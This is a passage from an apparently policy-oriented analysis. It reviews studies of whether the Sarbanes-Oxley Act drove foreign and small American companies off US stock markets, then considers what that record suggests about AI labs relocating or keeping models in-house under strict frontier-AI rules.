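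Watanabe (2025), in *Written Testimony of Frank Watanabe*, told Congress that the small drug company he ran, Arcutis Biotherapeutics, had spent about $11 million on Section 404(b) so far. Arcutis first had to comply in 2021, before it had sold anything, because its public float had passed $700 million. Complying roughly doubled its audit fees. Its share price then fell, which exempted it for 2023, but it kept its compliance systems because it expected to exceed the threshold again, as it did the next year.

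SOX makes little sense for a company like Arcutis, which had no sales to misreport. But the $11 million is less than 1 per cent of the $1.4 billion it has spent on developing its products. Watanabe asked Congress to raise the thresholds and did not suggest that Arcutis might leave the stock market.

Allen presented evidence of a larger, indirect harm. She and two coauthors found that young, unprofitable companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents after they came under 404(b), while their financial reporting did not measurably improve. Mature companies were less likely to suffer and more likely to benefit.

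The witnesses disagreed about whether compliance is becoming more expensive. Cunningham called the burden "heavy and growing". John Coates, a Harvard law professor and the only witness to defend the law, said that audit fees had stayed nearly flat after inflation from 2012 to 2021 and had been flat or falling over the next two years (Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*). Both could be right if costs are rising in dollars but no faster than other prices. However, in one of the surveys that Cunningham relies on, the average cost barely changed, from $1.338 million in 2016 to $1.339 million in 2018.

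GAO also found that the figures differed from what people in the industry believed. In an annual survey, average internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, without adjusting for inflation. But one company's audit committee member told GAO that its auditor spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

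GAO also looked at companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it, though GAO warned that its sample of 98 companies was not representative. The increase is less than half of Iliev's $528,000 from 2004, even before adjusting for inflation. The 2007 standard and years of practice probably explain much of the difference, although the companies in GAO's sample already paid higher audit fees.

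Coates argued that repealing SOX would save companies less than they might expect, because investors and lenders would still want evidence of sound financial controls. Many private companies already pay auditors for a similar report on their controls, although the law does not require it. If he is right, a company that left the American market to escape SOX would probably still have to pay for some of the same work.

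## Did foreign companies stop listing in the United States?

Foreign companies could avoid SOX more easily than American ones. An American company normally lists its shares at home, but a Dutch or Brazilian company that wants foreign investors can add a second listing, called a cross-listing, in New York, London or elsewhere. It can choose London over New York without moving any employees. If strict rules drive any business abroad, they should drive away cross-listings long before factories or research labs.

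Foreign companies also provide a good comparison group, because SOX covers only some of those that trade in the United States. Most trade through American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that a bank issues to represent a company's shares. The level of a company's ADRs determines whether it has to comply.

| ADR level | How the shares trade | Does SOX apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through dealers, outside the main exchanges | No |
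| 2 | On an American exchange | Yes |
| 3 | Usually on an American exchange, after a public sale of new shares | Yes |
| 4 | Privately, among large institutions | No |

Companies at levels 1 and 4 have American investors but aren't subject to SOX. If SOX did damage, it should show up at levels 2 and 3 but not at 1 and 4. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies choose their own level, and larger and faster-growing ones are more likely to choose an exchange listing.

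### New York or London?

*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) covers 1,503 foreign listings on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), Nasdaq and the London Stock Exchange from June 1995 to June 2006. In the raw numbers, the American exchanges' share of these listings fell from 78 per cent before SOX to 36 per cent afterwards. Most of London's gains came on the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), its junior market for small companies, where foreign listings rose from less than one a month to more than five.

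The London Stock Exchange advertised its AIM market to small companies as a way to avoid the costs of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). It also surveyed 80 companies that had listed in London, and 90 per cent of those that had considered the United States said SOX made London more attractive. But the survey left out companies that had chosen New York, and the exchange had an obvious interest in the result.

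The timing also suggests that SOX did not cause the whole decline. Foreign listings on American exchanges fell from 167 in 2000 to 71 in 2001, after the technology bubble burst and before Congress passed SOX.

To separate the effect of SOX from other influences, Piotroski and Srinivasan modelled how companies choose between the two countries. Their model estimates the probability of an American listing from a company's size, profitability, growth prospects, industry, auditor and home country, whether it was raising money, and how the exchanges were performing. They included only companies that met Nasdaq's listing requirements, since the others could not have chosen an American listing.

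Two variables account for changes unrelated to SOX. One is the number of foreign companies entering the United States each month at levels 1 and 4, which should fall if foreigners were losing interest in America for other reasons. The other compares the number of domestic companies joining each exchange, which should show whether AIM was also becoming more popular with British companies.

With all this taken into account, a small company choosing between Nasdaq and AIM was about 28 per cent less likely to choose Nasdaq after SOX. Among companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's Main Market, where larger companies list, the likelihood of choosing Nasdaq rose by about 1 per cent. For companies big enough for the NYSE, Piotroski and Srinivasan found no statistically significant change, but the estimate was negative and the comparison included only 93 London listings, so a modest effect could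 have gone undetected.

A split by size makes sense if much of the cost of compliance is fixed. However, most of these companies had not yet paid for Section 404, because the sample ends in June 2006 and foreign companies' first reports on their controls covered financial years ending after 15 July 2006. The small companies that chose AIM were avoiding a cost they expected, before regulators relaxed the auditing standard. The effect may have weakened after 2007, but the sample ends too early to show whether it did.

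### What the United States lost and gained

Piotroski and Srinivasan then fitted the model to 703 listings from before SOX and used it to predict where the 318 companies that listed afterwards would have listed if companies had kept choosing in the same way. Before SOX, 87 per cent of the companies chose the United States. The model predicted that 69 per cent would do so afterwards, but 47 per cent did.

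Nearly half of the fall therefore came from changes in which companies sought foreign listings after 2002 and in conditions on the exchanges, not from a new reluctance to list in America. The other 22 percentage points might be due to SOX, other changes the model leaves out, or both.

| | Listed in the United States | Listed in London |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted the United States | 132 | 86, worth about $36.5 billion |
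| Model predicted London | 16, worth about $24.6 billion | 84 |

The 86 companies that unexpectedly chose London were smaller and less profitable than those that chose the United States as predicted, and most came from developed countries. The 16 that unexpectedly chose the United States were much larger on average, and 15 came from emerging economies.

A theory known as bonding would explain this difference. In a country with weak courts, a company's controlling shareholder can often enrich himself at the expense of other investors, who therefore pay less for the shares. The company can reassure them by listing in a country with stricter law, which then applies to it. If SOX made American law stricter, it made an American listing more reassuring. The chief executive of WNS, an outsourcing company that had recently listed on the NYSE, made this case in the Wall Street Journal in 2006, praising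 SOX for improving how companies are run. Investors need less reassurance about a company from a country with strong investor protection, so for a small company of this kind the cost of SOX could easily outweigh the benefit.

On these figures, the United States lost about $12 billion of market value on balance, a little more than the value of three average foreign companies that listed on its exchanges. In their 2014 review, Coates and Srinivasan write that the same study found a net gain in market value, because the larger arrivals more than made up for the small companies lost. The 2008 figures don't support this, although Srinivasan worked on both papers.

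The claim is true only of the 69 companies that went to AIM, which were worth about $10 billion. Another 17 went to London's Main Market and were worth almost three times as much. In 2008 Piotroski and Srinivasan left open whether the gains outweighed the losses, which was the safer conclusion.

Both totals are fairly uncertain. Seven companies on the NYSE account for about $21 billion of the gain, so a few different decisions could have changed the balance. The model would also have misplaced some companies even if Congress had never passed SOX. Such errors may best explain the 17 companies on the Main Market, because Piotroski and Srinivasan found no decline in interest in U.S. listings among companies choosing between U.S. exchanges and the Main Market.

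Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, were more confident that SOX had done no harm. They used companies' choices from 1990 to 2001 to predict how many would have American listings after SOX, and found no shortfall. When they used only the years from 1997 to 2001, they found a shortfall in 2004 and 2005, but London had a larger one.

They also argued that AIM's growth did not take listings from American exchanges, because the typical AIM company would never have listed on one. Their evidence for this is weaker. According to Piotroski and Srinivasan, the commercial database that Doidge and his coauthors used had figures for only 80 of their 258 AIM companies, and 21 of those 80 were eligible for Nasdaq. Piotroski and Srinivasan looked up small companies' filings by hand and found that 159 of 303 were eligible. Nasdaq does seem to have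 lost some small foreign companies because of SOX or something that happened at the same time.

### What a New York listing was worth

Foreign companies might have kept listing in New York while benefiting less from it. Researchers test this with the cross-listing premium, the extra value that investors give a foreign company because its shares also trade in the United States. They usually measure it as the difference in Tobin's q between cross-listed companies and otherwise similar ones. Tobin's q is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

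Doidge and colleagues estimated the premium for every year from 1990 to 2005. They found a significant premium each year for companies on the American exchanges, and no convincing sign that it had shrunk after SOX. Companies that listed in London had no premium in any year.

London's rules may explain why. Foreign companies with a secondary listing there did not have to follow Britain's corporate governance code or explain why they ignored it. AIM required little more than an approved adviser and a general duty of disclosure. A company that chose London to escape SOX therefore had less paperwork, but it also gave up any premium investors paid for American supervision.

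Litvak (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Cross-Listing Premium*, found that the premium fell at first. She compared company values at the end of 2001, before SOX, with values at the end of 2002. Tobin's q fell by about 17 per cent for companies at levels 2 and 3, which had to comply with SOX. It fell by about 7 per cent for companies at levels 1 and 4, which traded in the United States but were exempt, and by about 10 per cent for similar companies with no American listing. The decline was thus roughly 10 percentage points larger for the companies covered by SOX than for the exempt ones.

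A general loss of interest in American markets cannot easily explain that gap, because it would have hurt companies at every level. But the size of the gap is uncertain. Litvak paired each cross-listed company with one of similar size from the same country and industry. A simple before-and-after comparison of the pairs showed only a small, statistically insignificant fall in Tobin's q, though some of her other tests on the pairs showed larger losses.

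The losses were greatest for small, risky and profitable companies, and for those that already disclosed a lot or came from well-governed countries. This fits the results on new listings, because companies that investors already trusted had to pay to comply with SOX and gained little from it.

The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they cover different periods. Litvak measured a single year, when investors had just learned that SOX would apply to foreign companies and could only guess how regulators would enforce it. The premium moved up and down over the 16 years that Doidge and his coauthors studied, so a fall in one year may not stand out. They also looked at what an exchange listing was worth compared with having no listing abroad, while Litvak mainly studied SOX's effect on companies that already traded in America.

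Both can be right. Litvak notes that, in other work, Doidge and his coauthors found that the premium for levels 2 and 3 over levels 1 and 4 rose again from 2003 to 2005. She suggests investors may have learned more about the costs and benefits of SOX. The SEC also kept postponing Section 404 for foreign companies during those years, which may have helped the premium recover. If investors overreacted in 2002, share prices just after a law passes are a poor guide to its lasting cost.

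### Which companies left?

Foreign companies already listed in the United States could also leave, and more did so after SOX. Marosi and Massoud, cited by Piotroski and Srinivasan, counted 96 foreign companies that ended their SEC registration from 2002 to 2005, compared with 22 in the previous twelve years.

Most foreign companies that left the New York exchanges were not fleeing regulation. Doidge and colleagues counted 726 that left from 1990 to 2005, and only 95 chose to. Most of the others disappeared in mergers, got into financial trouble or failed to meet the exchange's standards. Voluntary departures became more common after 2000, but they rose faster in London, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not apply. Leaving was easier in London, though, so the comparison makes New York look better than it should.

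In 1997, 3.9 per cent of the foreign companies listed on the NYSE left, compared with 8.7 per cent in 2009, according to *United States Securities Regulation and Foreign Private Issuers* (2011), an article in the American Business Law Journal. The increase doesn't isolate the effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because by 2009 there had also been a global financial crisis and leaving had become easier.

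A rule that the SEC adopted in March 2007 made it easier for foreign companies to leave the US market. The old limit of 300 American shareholders had made leaving hard for many of them, partly because they had to trace those shareholders through brokers and banks around the world. Even for a company under the limit, some reporting duties were only suspended, and they returned if the number rose again.

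If SOX had trapped many foreign companies, departures should have surged when the SEC made it easier to leave. *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2008) examined 144 foreign companies that left a major American exchange and ended their SEC registration between 2002 and 2008. About half, 73, left after the new rule. Departures jumped in the second half of 2007 but were back to normal in 2008. American exchanges had 866 foreign companies at the end of 2005, so roughly one in twelve left in the rule's first two years.

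Doidge and his coauthors tested two explanations for these departures. The first is that American markets had lost their competitiveness because laws such as SOX had made a listing a waste of money. In that case, leaving should benefit all of a company's shareholders, and its share price should rise when it announces its departure. The second, based on bonding, is that a company's insiders accept American law because it helps them raise money cheaply, but no longer want to be bound by it once the company stops growing and doesn't need the money. In that case, the companies that leave should be slow-growing, and their outside shareholders should lose.

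The evidence mostly favours bonding. Companies that left were growing more slowly than those that stayed, had more cash than they needed, and had seen their shares perform poorly for years. Before the 2007 rule, share prices fell when companies announced that they were leaving. After it, the average reaction was close to zero, perhaps because investors had expected the announcements or because these companies had gained little from being listed in America. Prices fell most when the company still had good prospects for growth, which is when the protection of American law should matter most to outside investors.

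This test shows who lost from the departures, but it does not rule out SOX as a cause. Under the bonding theory, a law that makes it harder for insiders to enrich themselves gives some of them a reason to leave the US market. SOX could have led these companies to leave by restraining insiders, as Congress intended.

A study by Hostak and colleagues, reviewed by Coates and Srinivasan, supports the same conclusion. The foreign companies that left voluntarily after SOX had less independent boards, tended to come from countries with weak investor protection, and had controlling shareholders with more power than their share of the profits would justify. This is consistent with Litvak's finding that well-governed companies lost the most value in 2002, because investors set share prices while insiders decide whether to leave. The insiders of a well-run company had little to hide and so less reason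 to go, even if SOX cost the company money.

It is still unclear whether SOX hurt foreign companies on average. Li concluded that it imposed net costs on them, and Litvak had earlier found that their share prices fell on news that they would have to comply. Doidge and colleagues found no clear evidence of harm on days with such news. Their results depended on the benchmark, and signs of damage appeared mostly when small companies had the same weight as large ones. But they also found that the share prices of the smaller companies that left after the 2007 rule had reacted worse than others to the news in 2002, so SOX was probably a real burden for at least these companies.

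### What else was changing

These researchers disagree about the overall cost of SOX, but their findings on company size are consistent. Large foreign companies kept choosing New York, while smaller ones were more likely to go to London and lost more value in 2002. Similarly, Coates and Srinivasan report that fewer foreign companies sold bonds to the American public after SOX, and that those that did were larger.

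It is harder to say how much of this SOX caused, because three other things happened at about the same time. The first was the growth of AIM, which opened only in 1995 and quickly attracted British companies as well as foreign ones. Piotroski and Srinivasan allow for this by tracking domestic listings, but that measure would miss anything that made AIM more attractive to foreign companies in particular, such as the exchange's marketing abroad.

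The EU also changed its accounting rules, requiring its listed companies to use international standards from 2005. London accepted these accounts, while companies listed in the United States still had to reconcile theirs with American rules. Before SOX, EU companies were more likely than similar companies from elsewhere to choose the United States, and afterwards they were less likely to. Piotroski and Srinivasan attribute the reversal to the accounting standards, which would have drawn European companies towards London even without SOX.

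The Enron and WorldCom scandals may have reduced the premium, whatever Congress did, by convincing investors that American supervision was worth less than they had thought. Litvak's earlier study counts against this explanation, because it found no significant fall in the relative value of foreign companies when WorldCom admitted its fraud. She did not test Enron, but investors had already absorbed much of that news by the date her measurements began. Still, SOX followed the scandals so closely that no before-and-after comparison can fully separate their effects.

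Piotroski and Srinivasan's method also misses companies that reacted to SOX by listing in Hong Kong, staying at home or using the exempt levels of ADR. Doidge and his coauthors' counts cover the exempt levels, and they show no rush to use them. The number of private placements at level 4 hardly changed from 1999 to 2005, and the number of foreign companies trading through dealers fell by about a tenth in 2003 and then levelled off. These levels offered access to American money without SOX, but they are poor substitutes for an exchange because they reach fewer investors.

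## Did American companies leave the stock market, and did investment go abroad?

An American company could not avoid SOX by moving its headquarters. It had to leave the stock market or never join it. The two main ways to leave were going private and going dark. A company goes private when a buyer, often an investment fund, purchases all its shares and they stop trading. It goes dark when it ends its SEC registration but its shares keep trading informally among dealers.

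### Going private

Low share prices and well-funded buyout firms could have led American companies to sell after 2002 even without SOX, so *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, 2009) compared the United States with 17 other countries. It examined about 3,100 takeovers of listed companies from 2000 to 2004 and recorded whether the buyer was private or listed. A private buyer usually takes the company out of SOX, while a listed American buyer keeps it in. If private buyers made a larger share of takeovers everywhere, the reason might be cheap credit, but a bigger increase in the United States might be due to SOX.

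Across all takeovers, private buyers' share did not rise more in the United States than abroad. It did among the smallest quarter of companies on each exchange (on average, those worth less than about $18 million), rising from 40 to 54 per cent in the United States but only from 45 to 46 per cent abroad. The gap is narrower when the comparison is limited to Canada and Western Europe, where the share rose from 53 to 60 per cent, but the estimated effect held up when Kamar and his coauthors used only those countries.

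All of the effect came in the first year. With other influences held constant, the chance that a small American target went to a private buyer rose from 39 to 64 per cent in the eleven months to June 2003, then returned to normal. Larger companies showed no effect in either period.

Few companies were involved. Relative to the trend abroad, takeovers of small American companies rose from about 21 to 29 a quarter. That is about 30 extra takeovers in the first year, out of some 6,500 public companies.

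Kamar and his coauthors think that the companies least suited to SOX anticipated its costs and left the stock market quickly. If so, some of them left to avoid costs they mostly would never have paid, because Congress eventually exempted companies this small from the auditor's report.

Kamar and his coauthors looked only at purchases by private buyers, to test whether buyout funds simply had more money to spend in America than elsewhere. In the first year after SOX, the chance that a small American company bought by a private buyer was public rose from 24 to 33 per cent. More money alone would not explain this shift towards public companies. However, the study cannot separate the effect of SOX from everything else that followed Enron in the United States, as American courts, stock exchanges and investors all became more suspicious of public companies at about the same time.

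Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, found no increase in going private after SOX when they separated companies that went private from those that went dark, whose shares kept trading. Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and firms' going-private decisions*, had counted American companies that went private from 1998 to May 2005 and found that the quarterly number rose after SOX, but their count included companies that had gone dark.

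Going private did not always free a company from SOX, either. Buyers often fund a large buyout partly by selling high-yield bonds, which are riskier and pay more interest. If the company sells these bonds to the public, it still has to report to the SEC and comply with most of SOX.

Buyers who wanted to escape SOX should have switched from high-yield bonds to other kinds of debt, which were widely available. Bartlett's *Going Private but Staying Public* (2009) tested this on 468 buyouts from the eight years around the law. It found no significant change overall in how often buyers used high-yield bonds. Their use fell slightly in small and medium-sized deals and rose significantly in large ones.

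This counts strongly against the idea that SOX caused the famous buyouts of the 2000s, because their buyers could have avoided the law and mostly chose not to. It is weaker evidence about tiny companies. According to Kamar and his coauthors, Bartlett found that deals of that size hardly ever used public debt, before or after SOX, so almost every small company that went private escaped the law.

### Going dark

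Going dark is cheaper than a buyout because nobody has to buy the whole company. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 300 shareholders "of record", or fewer than 500 if it is very small. A broker who holds shares for thousands of customers counts as one shareholder of record, so companies with many investors can qualify. Others can get below the limit through a reverse split, for example by turning every 1,000 shares into one and paying off anyone who owned fewer.

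Leuz and his coauthors went through about 5,000 filings by American companies that ended their registration from 1998 to 2004. They left out filings made because of mergers, liquidations or other ordinary reasons, and sorted the rest.

| Year | Went dark | Went private |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28 | 23 |
| 1999 | 29 | 54 |
| 2000 | 14 | 72 |
| 2001 | 43 | 81 |
| 2002 | 65 | 61 |
| 2003 | 183 | 79 |
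| 2004 | 122 | 66 |

Leuz and colleagues attribute about ten extra companies going dark each month to SOX, after allowing for share prices, the market for new offerings and the long-term trend. That comes to roughly 290 companies over the 29 months to the end of 2004.

The timing supports their explanation. More companies went dark when Congress passed SOX, and again after the SEC proposed its rules for Section 404 in October 2002. Fewer did so after February 2004, when the SEC gave companies a long extension. A weak stock market would not produce that pattern. This is the clearest evidence that SOX made some American companies leave.

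But they were very small. Half of the companies that went dark were worth less than $4 million, compared with a median of about $59 million for companies that could have gone dark but didn't. At the average value of $25 million, all 484 companies in the table would have been worth $12 billion together, a third of the value of the 86 foreign companies that unexpectedly chose London over New York.

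The companies usually said they wanted to save the cost of reporting. This was probably true for many of them, since they tended to be in financial trouble and had few prospects for growth. Yet share prices fell by about 10 per cent on average when companies announced they were going dark. Investors may have taken the decision as a sign that business was worse than they had thought, or they may have suspected that insiders wanted less scrutiny.

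Leuz and his coauthors found evidence of both. Companies with fewer independent directors and no large institutional shareholders were more likely to go dark. So were companies with spare cash and little to invest it in, where insiders have an opportunity to spend it on themselves. After SOX, spare cash became a stronger predictor of going dark and financial distress a weaker one. Few companies published even basic information on their websites after going dark, although that would have cost them almost nothing.

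As with the foreign companies that left New York, SOX seems to have driven out some companies by raising their costs and others by constraining their insiders. Lawmakers should worry about the first group. The second group's departure is closer to what Congress wanted, although those companies' outside shareholders ended up with less protection than before.

### Not going public

A private company can avoid SOX by never holding an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The most common evidence that SOX damaged American markets is a sharp fall in IPOs. An average of 310 companies a year went public in the United States from 1980 to 2000, compared with 99 a year from 2001 to 2012, according to *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?* (Gao, Ritter and Zhu, 2013). IPOs by companies with annual sales under $50 million fell by 83 per cent, and IPOs by larger companies fell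 by about half.

The fall began too early for SOX to have caused it. There were 274 small-company IPOs in 2000, 24 in 2001 and 13 in 2002, so most of the drop came in the year before SOX, after the technology bubble burst.

If SOX was preventing a recovery, the number should have risen after regulators relaxed the Section 404 rules in June 2007. Instead it fell from 55 in 2007 to 4 in both 2008 and 2009, and was still only 19 in 2012. The financial crisis explains the low numbers in 2008 and 2009 better than any rule does, so the lack of a recovery is weaker evidence that SOX was not to blame than the collapse in 2001 is.

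Gao and his coauthors also ran a regression on quarterly IPOs from 1975 to 2011, with a steady time trend, a variable for SOX, and controls for economic growth and share prices. The trend was negative and significant, while the estimated effect of SOX was close to zero.

This test is weaker than it looks because its SOX variable covers only the third quarter of 2002 to the end of 2007, on the grounds that small companies got some relief after that. But the law still applied, and 2008 and 2009 had the fewest IPOs of any years since 1980. Treating them as years without SOX would tend to make the law look harmless.

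Their own explanation is that it has become less profitable to be a small company. New technology spreads faster, so a startup with a good product often earns more by selling itself to a large company, which already has the staff and customers to exploit it. Several facts fit this:

- Sales to other companies made up 20 per cent of successful exits by venture capital investors in 1990 and 1991, 60 per cent by 1998 to 2000, and about 90 per cent from 2001 to 2016, as Ritter (2017), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, an update of the study, reports.
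- Small companies were losing money more often long before SOX. In the 1980s, 42 per cent of those that had recently gone public made a loss in a given year, compared with 82 per cent from 2001 to 2011.
- Compliance costs don't account for those losses. When Gao and his coauthors added $650,000 a year back to each established small company's profits, only 4 to 5 per cent of the loss-making ones became profitable.
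- IPOs fell in Europe too. On the main markets of London, Paris, Milan and Frankfurt they dropped from 79 a year in the late 1990s to 41 a year from 2001 to 2009.

A gradual change in the economy should produce a gradual decline in IPOs, but the number fell suddenly. Gao and his coauthors acknowledge this problem, but reply that since 1997 there had been fewer IPOs than share prices would predict, so the bubble may have hidden the start of the decline.

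They count 74 American companies that went public abroad from 2005 to about 2011, compared with more than 650 that did so at home. The 74 raised $13.1 billion, of which $5 billion went to a single fund run by the buyout firm KKR, and that fund moved to the New York Stock Exchange in 2008. If SOX had been driving American companies into foreign markets, the number going public abroad should have been much larger.

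Bova, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2011), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Exit Strategies of Private Firms*, think SOX changed how owners of private companies sold their stakes. They used British companies as a control group and found a shift away from IPOs and towards sales to listed companies. The comparison should remove the effect of worldwide trends, but not of changes that were stronger in the United States, such as the rise of large technology companies that buy startups. Venture investors had already been moving from IPOs to sales for a decade before SOX.

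A listed buyer has to bring any company it purchases up to SOX standards, so it should pay less for one with poor financial controls. Bova and colleagues found that for a private company of median size, the difference between high and low compliance was worth about $1.3 million in the sale price. They found no such difference among targets that were already public. SOX therefore seems to have imposed some costs on private companies that it did not cover, and those companies did not avoid the costs by selling to a listed company.

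### Was 2021 the record year?

In his 2025 testimony, Coates argued that the data disprove any harm to IPOs from SOX, because 2021 was "the historical peak" and the law had been in force for almost two decades. He did not say whether his count included blank-cheque companies, which have no business of their own and raise money to buy one later. They made up more than half of the IPOs in 2021, so that year is a record only if they are counted. Gao and his coauthors leave them out, along with investment funds and very cheap shares, and their count peaked at 676 in 1996.

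Excluding shell companies makes more sense for judging SOX, because the question is whether the law discouraged operating businesses from going public, and a shell with nothing but cash has few financial controls to test. Leaving them out does undercount new public companies, since a private business can join the stock market by merging with a shell, but many shells never find a business to buy.

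Coates also cited a survey in which finance chiefs did not name SOX as a major deterrent to going public. According to Gao and his coauthors, the survey covered 336 companies that went public from 2000 to 2002. Those companies had not yet paid to comply with Section 404, and a survey of companies that did go public would miss those that SOX deterred.

A modest effect of regulation is still plausible. Averages published by Ritter and his coauthors imply that IPOs rose from 89 a year in 2010 to 2012 to about 135 a year in 2013 to 2016, after Congress had exempted most newly public companies from the auditor's report. Share prices were also rising, so only part of the increase can be due to the exemption.

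### Staying small

Companies could also stay on the stock market and keep their public float below the thresholds, for example by borrowing rather than selling new shares.

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2022), Ewens, Xiao and Xu, whose estimate Allen gave Congress, looked for bunching, which means unusually many companies just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Researchers compare the size of the bunch with the distribution of companies before the rule existed. This shows how far companies will go to avoid the rule, from which researchers can infer what companies think it costs them.

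Ewens and colleagues found significant bunching of companies below several thresholds for disclosure and governance rules. They estimated that the rules together cost the median public company 4.1 per cent of its market value, which is a large figure but covers more than SOX. In the version published in 2024, they examined three rules and put the cost of the cheapest at 1.2 per cent.

Estimates of this kind are based on what companies did rather than on managers' survey answers. But they cover companies close to a threshold, which bear a heavier burden than large companies do.

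Ewens and his coauthors found that regulation discouraged companies from going public more than it led them to go private. Much of the cost comes when a company first sets up its controls and reporting. A private company can still avoid that cost, but a public one can't recover it by leaving the stock market. Even so, they concluded that regulation explains only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies. Gao and his coauthors reached a similar conclusion by a quite different method.

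### Did investment shrink or move?

Critics predicted that companies would take fewer risks. Chief executives who can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts might prefer safe projects. Less risk-taking would matter more than a change in where shares trade, because it would affect factories and research.

Several early studies found such an effect. Cohen, Dey and Lys, whose results Kamar and colleagues summarise, found that after SOX companies spent less on research and on plant and equipment, and a smaller share of executives' pay depended on results. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter found that several measures of risk-taking fell more at American companies than at British and Canadian ones. Kang, Liu and Qi found that American companies became more cautious about investment than British ones.

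Comparing American companies with British and Canadian ones is better than comparing them with themselves before 2002, because investment was already falling after the technology bubble. But the bubble was larger in the United States, so American companies might have cut investment more than British and Canadian ones even without SOX.

Albuquerque and Zhu avoided this problem by comparing American companies with one another. They found the same decline among companies too small to have to comply with Section 404, and it began before Congress passed SOX. Section 404 is therefore unlikely to have caused it. The exempt companies still had to follow the rest of SOX, including the rule on certifying accounts, so their decline alone doesn't rule out the rest of the law as a cause. But because the decline began before the law passed, it is harder to attribute to any part of SOX.

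*Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, a 2007 draft paper, found that some forms of risk-taking fell among foreign companies with American listings that came under SOX, particularly those that were growing fast and already well governed. This fits Litvak's results on well-governed companies, but the draft covers only the first few years after SOX.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed this research in 2014, before Albuquerque and Zhu's study, and called it inconclusive. It is still inconclusive for companies in general. The harm is more likely among young companies without profits, which, according to Allen's testimony, cut their own research after they came under Section 404(b).

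None of these studies shows investment moving abroad. They mostly use companies' published accounts, which combine spending in every country. If an American company had closed a laboratory in Ohio and opened an identical one in Ireland, its reported research spending would have stayed the same. Studies based on these accounts can therefore detect a fall in a company's total investment, but not a move abroad.

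However, there is good reason to doubt that much relocation happened. SOX covered an American company's operations wherever they were, so a laboratory in Ireland would have needed the same financial controls as one in Ohio. Moving it would have cost money without reducing the compliance burden.

Leakage is harder to rule out. If SOX did make American public companies more cautious, foreign competitors and private American companies could have taken up some of the projects that the public companies dropped. Measuring this would require data on the competitors as well as on the companies that SOX covered, but these studies used the competitors only to estimate what would have happened without the law.

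## How good a guide is Sarbanes-Oxley, and what do other industries show?

SOX pushed some small companies off the American stock market and kept others from joining it, while large ones mostly stayed. Some differences between SOX and a strict rule on frontier AI would make companies less likely to leave than the SOX record suggests, and others would make them more likely to.

### How would a strict AI rule differ from SOX?

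Companies could escape SOX by giving up a legal status, without moving their factories or staff. A lab trying to escape a rule on training would have to move its chips, its researchers or both. That costs far more, so in this respect the SOX comparison overstates how many labs would leave.

However, SOX is a poor test of whether regulation drives relocation, because companies could not escape it by moving operations abroad. A rule that applied only to training in the United States would give labs a reason to move that SOX did not give companies.

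The leading labs are similar in size to the companies that stayed. The largest American companies spent an average of $5.9 million complying with Section 404 in the first year. That would be 1.2 per cent of revenue for a lab with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties in the state laws, and a smaller share for a larger lab. A rule that mostly requires documents and audits should therefore drive away few of the leading labs.

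A rule that delays releases costs larger labs more. A three-month delay to a model that would have earned $500 million a month could cost $1.5 billion, and a lab with twice the sales could lose twice as much. SOX had no cost of that kind, so large labs might not stay as readily as large companies did.

Companies avoiding SOX also had a good alternative in London. In June 2006 the London Stock Exchange listed 591 foreign companies, compared with 780 on the NYSE and Nasdaq, and Piotroski and Srinivasan considered British shareholder protections comparable to American ones. A lab leaving the United States probably has no equivalent of London, so a federal rule is less likely to drive labs abroad. State rules are closer to the SOX case because a lab avoiding California's law can find engineers and electricity in Texas.

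Staying under SOX had a benefit, since investors paid more for foreign companies with New York listings, apparently because they trusted American supervision. SOX protected the investors who financed the company, but AI safety rules mostly protect strangers, such as the people a model-designed pathogen might infect, so customers have less reason to pay extra for a model covered by those rules. Some will, since a hospital or a bank may prefer a model that outsiders have tested, but the reward for staying is probably smaller than it was under SOX.

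The most important difference between SOX and strict AI regulation is that SOX never stopped anyone from selling a product. A company with weak financial controls could say so in its annual report and carry on, and many did for years. A lab would have no such option if a regulator could block a release or cap training, so it would have a much stronger incentive to move. The SOX record is a reasonable guide to the disclosure laws in California and New York, but a poor one to a licensing regime.

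SOX covered about 6,500 companies, so the country could lose hundreds of tiny ones without much harm. But only a handful of labs build frontier models. If there were five and one left, the country would lose a fifth of its frontier labs even though most had stayed.

### Going dark and keeping a model in-house

A lab could also respond to a strict rule without moving anything, by training a model and using it internally instead of selling it. This resembles going dark, because customers and regulators see less of the model.

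Going dark usually lowered a company's share price, and the companies that did it were mostly tiny and had little need to raise new money. AI labs need a lot of money from both customers and investors, so few could afford to stop selling models altogether.

But a lab doesn't have to withdraw completely. A company could not go dark for half of its shares, while a lab can sell last year's model and keep its best one for its own engineers, who might use it to write code or design its successor. The lab gives up some income but still gets much of the benefit, so keeping a model in-house is probably a more tempting way to avoid AI rules than going dark was to avoid SOX. The models that labs hold back could also be the most capable.

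The temptation to keep models internal depends on how much more strictly the law treats release than internal use, and both the EU and California already go easier on internal use. If lawmakers made release much harder and left that gap open, they would give labs an incentive to hold models back. As with going dark, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lab was saving money or avoiding scrutiny.

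### Token sales after the DAO report

Sarbanes-Oxley can't show what firms do when they can escape a rule by moving, or when a rule bans their business outright. Other industries have faced both situations, and they differ in how easily they can move. Selling digital tokens takes little more than a website and a legal address, mining Bitcoin takes a warehouse full of machines, and making cement takes a plant that can't be shipped elsewhere.

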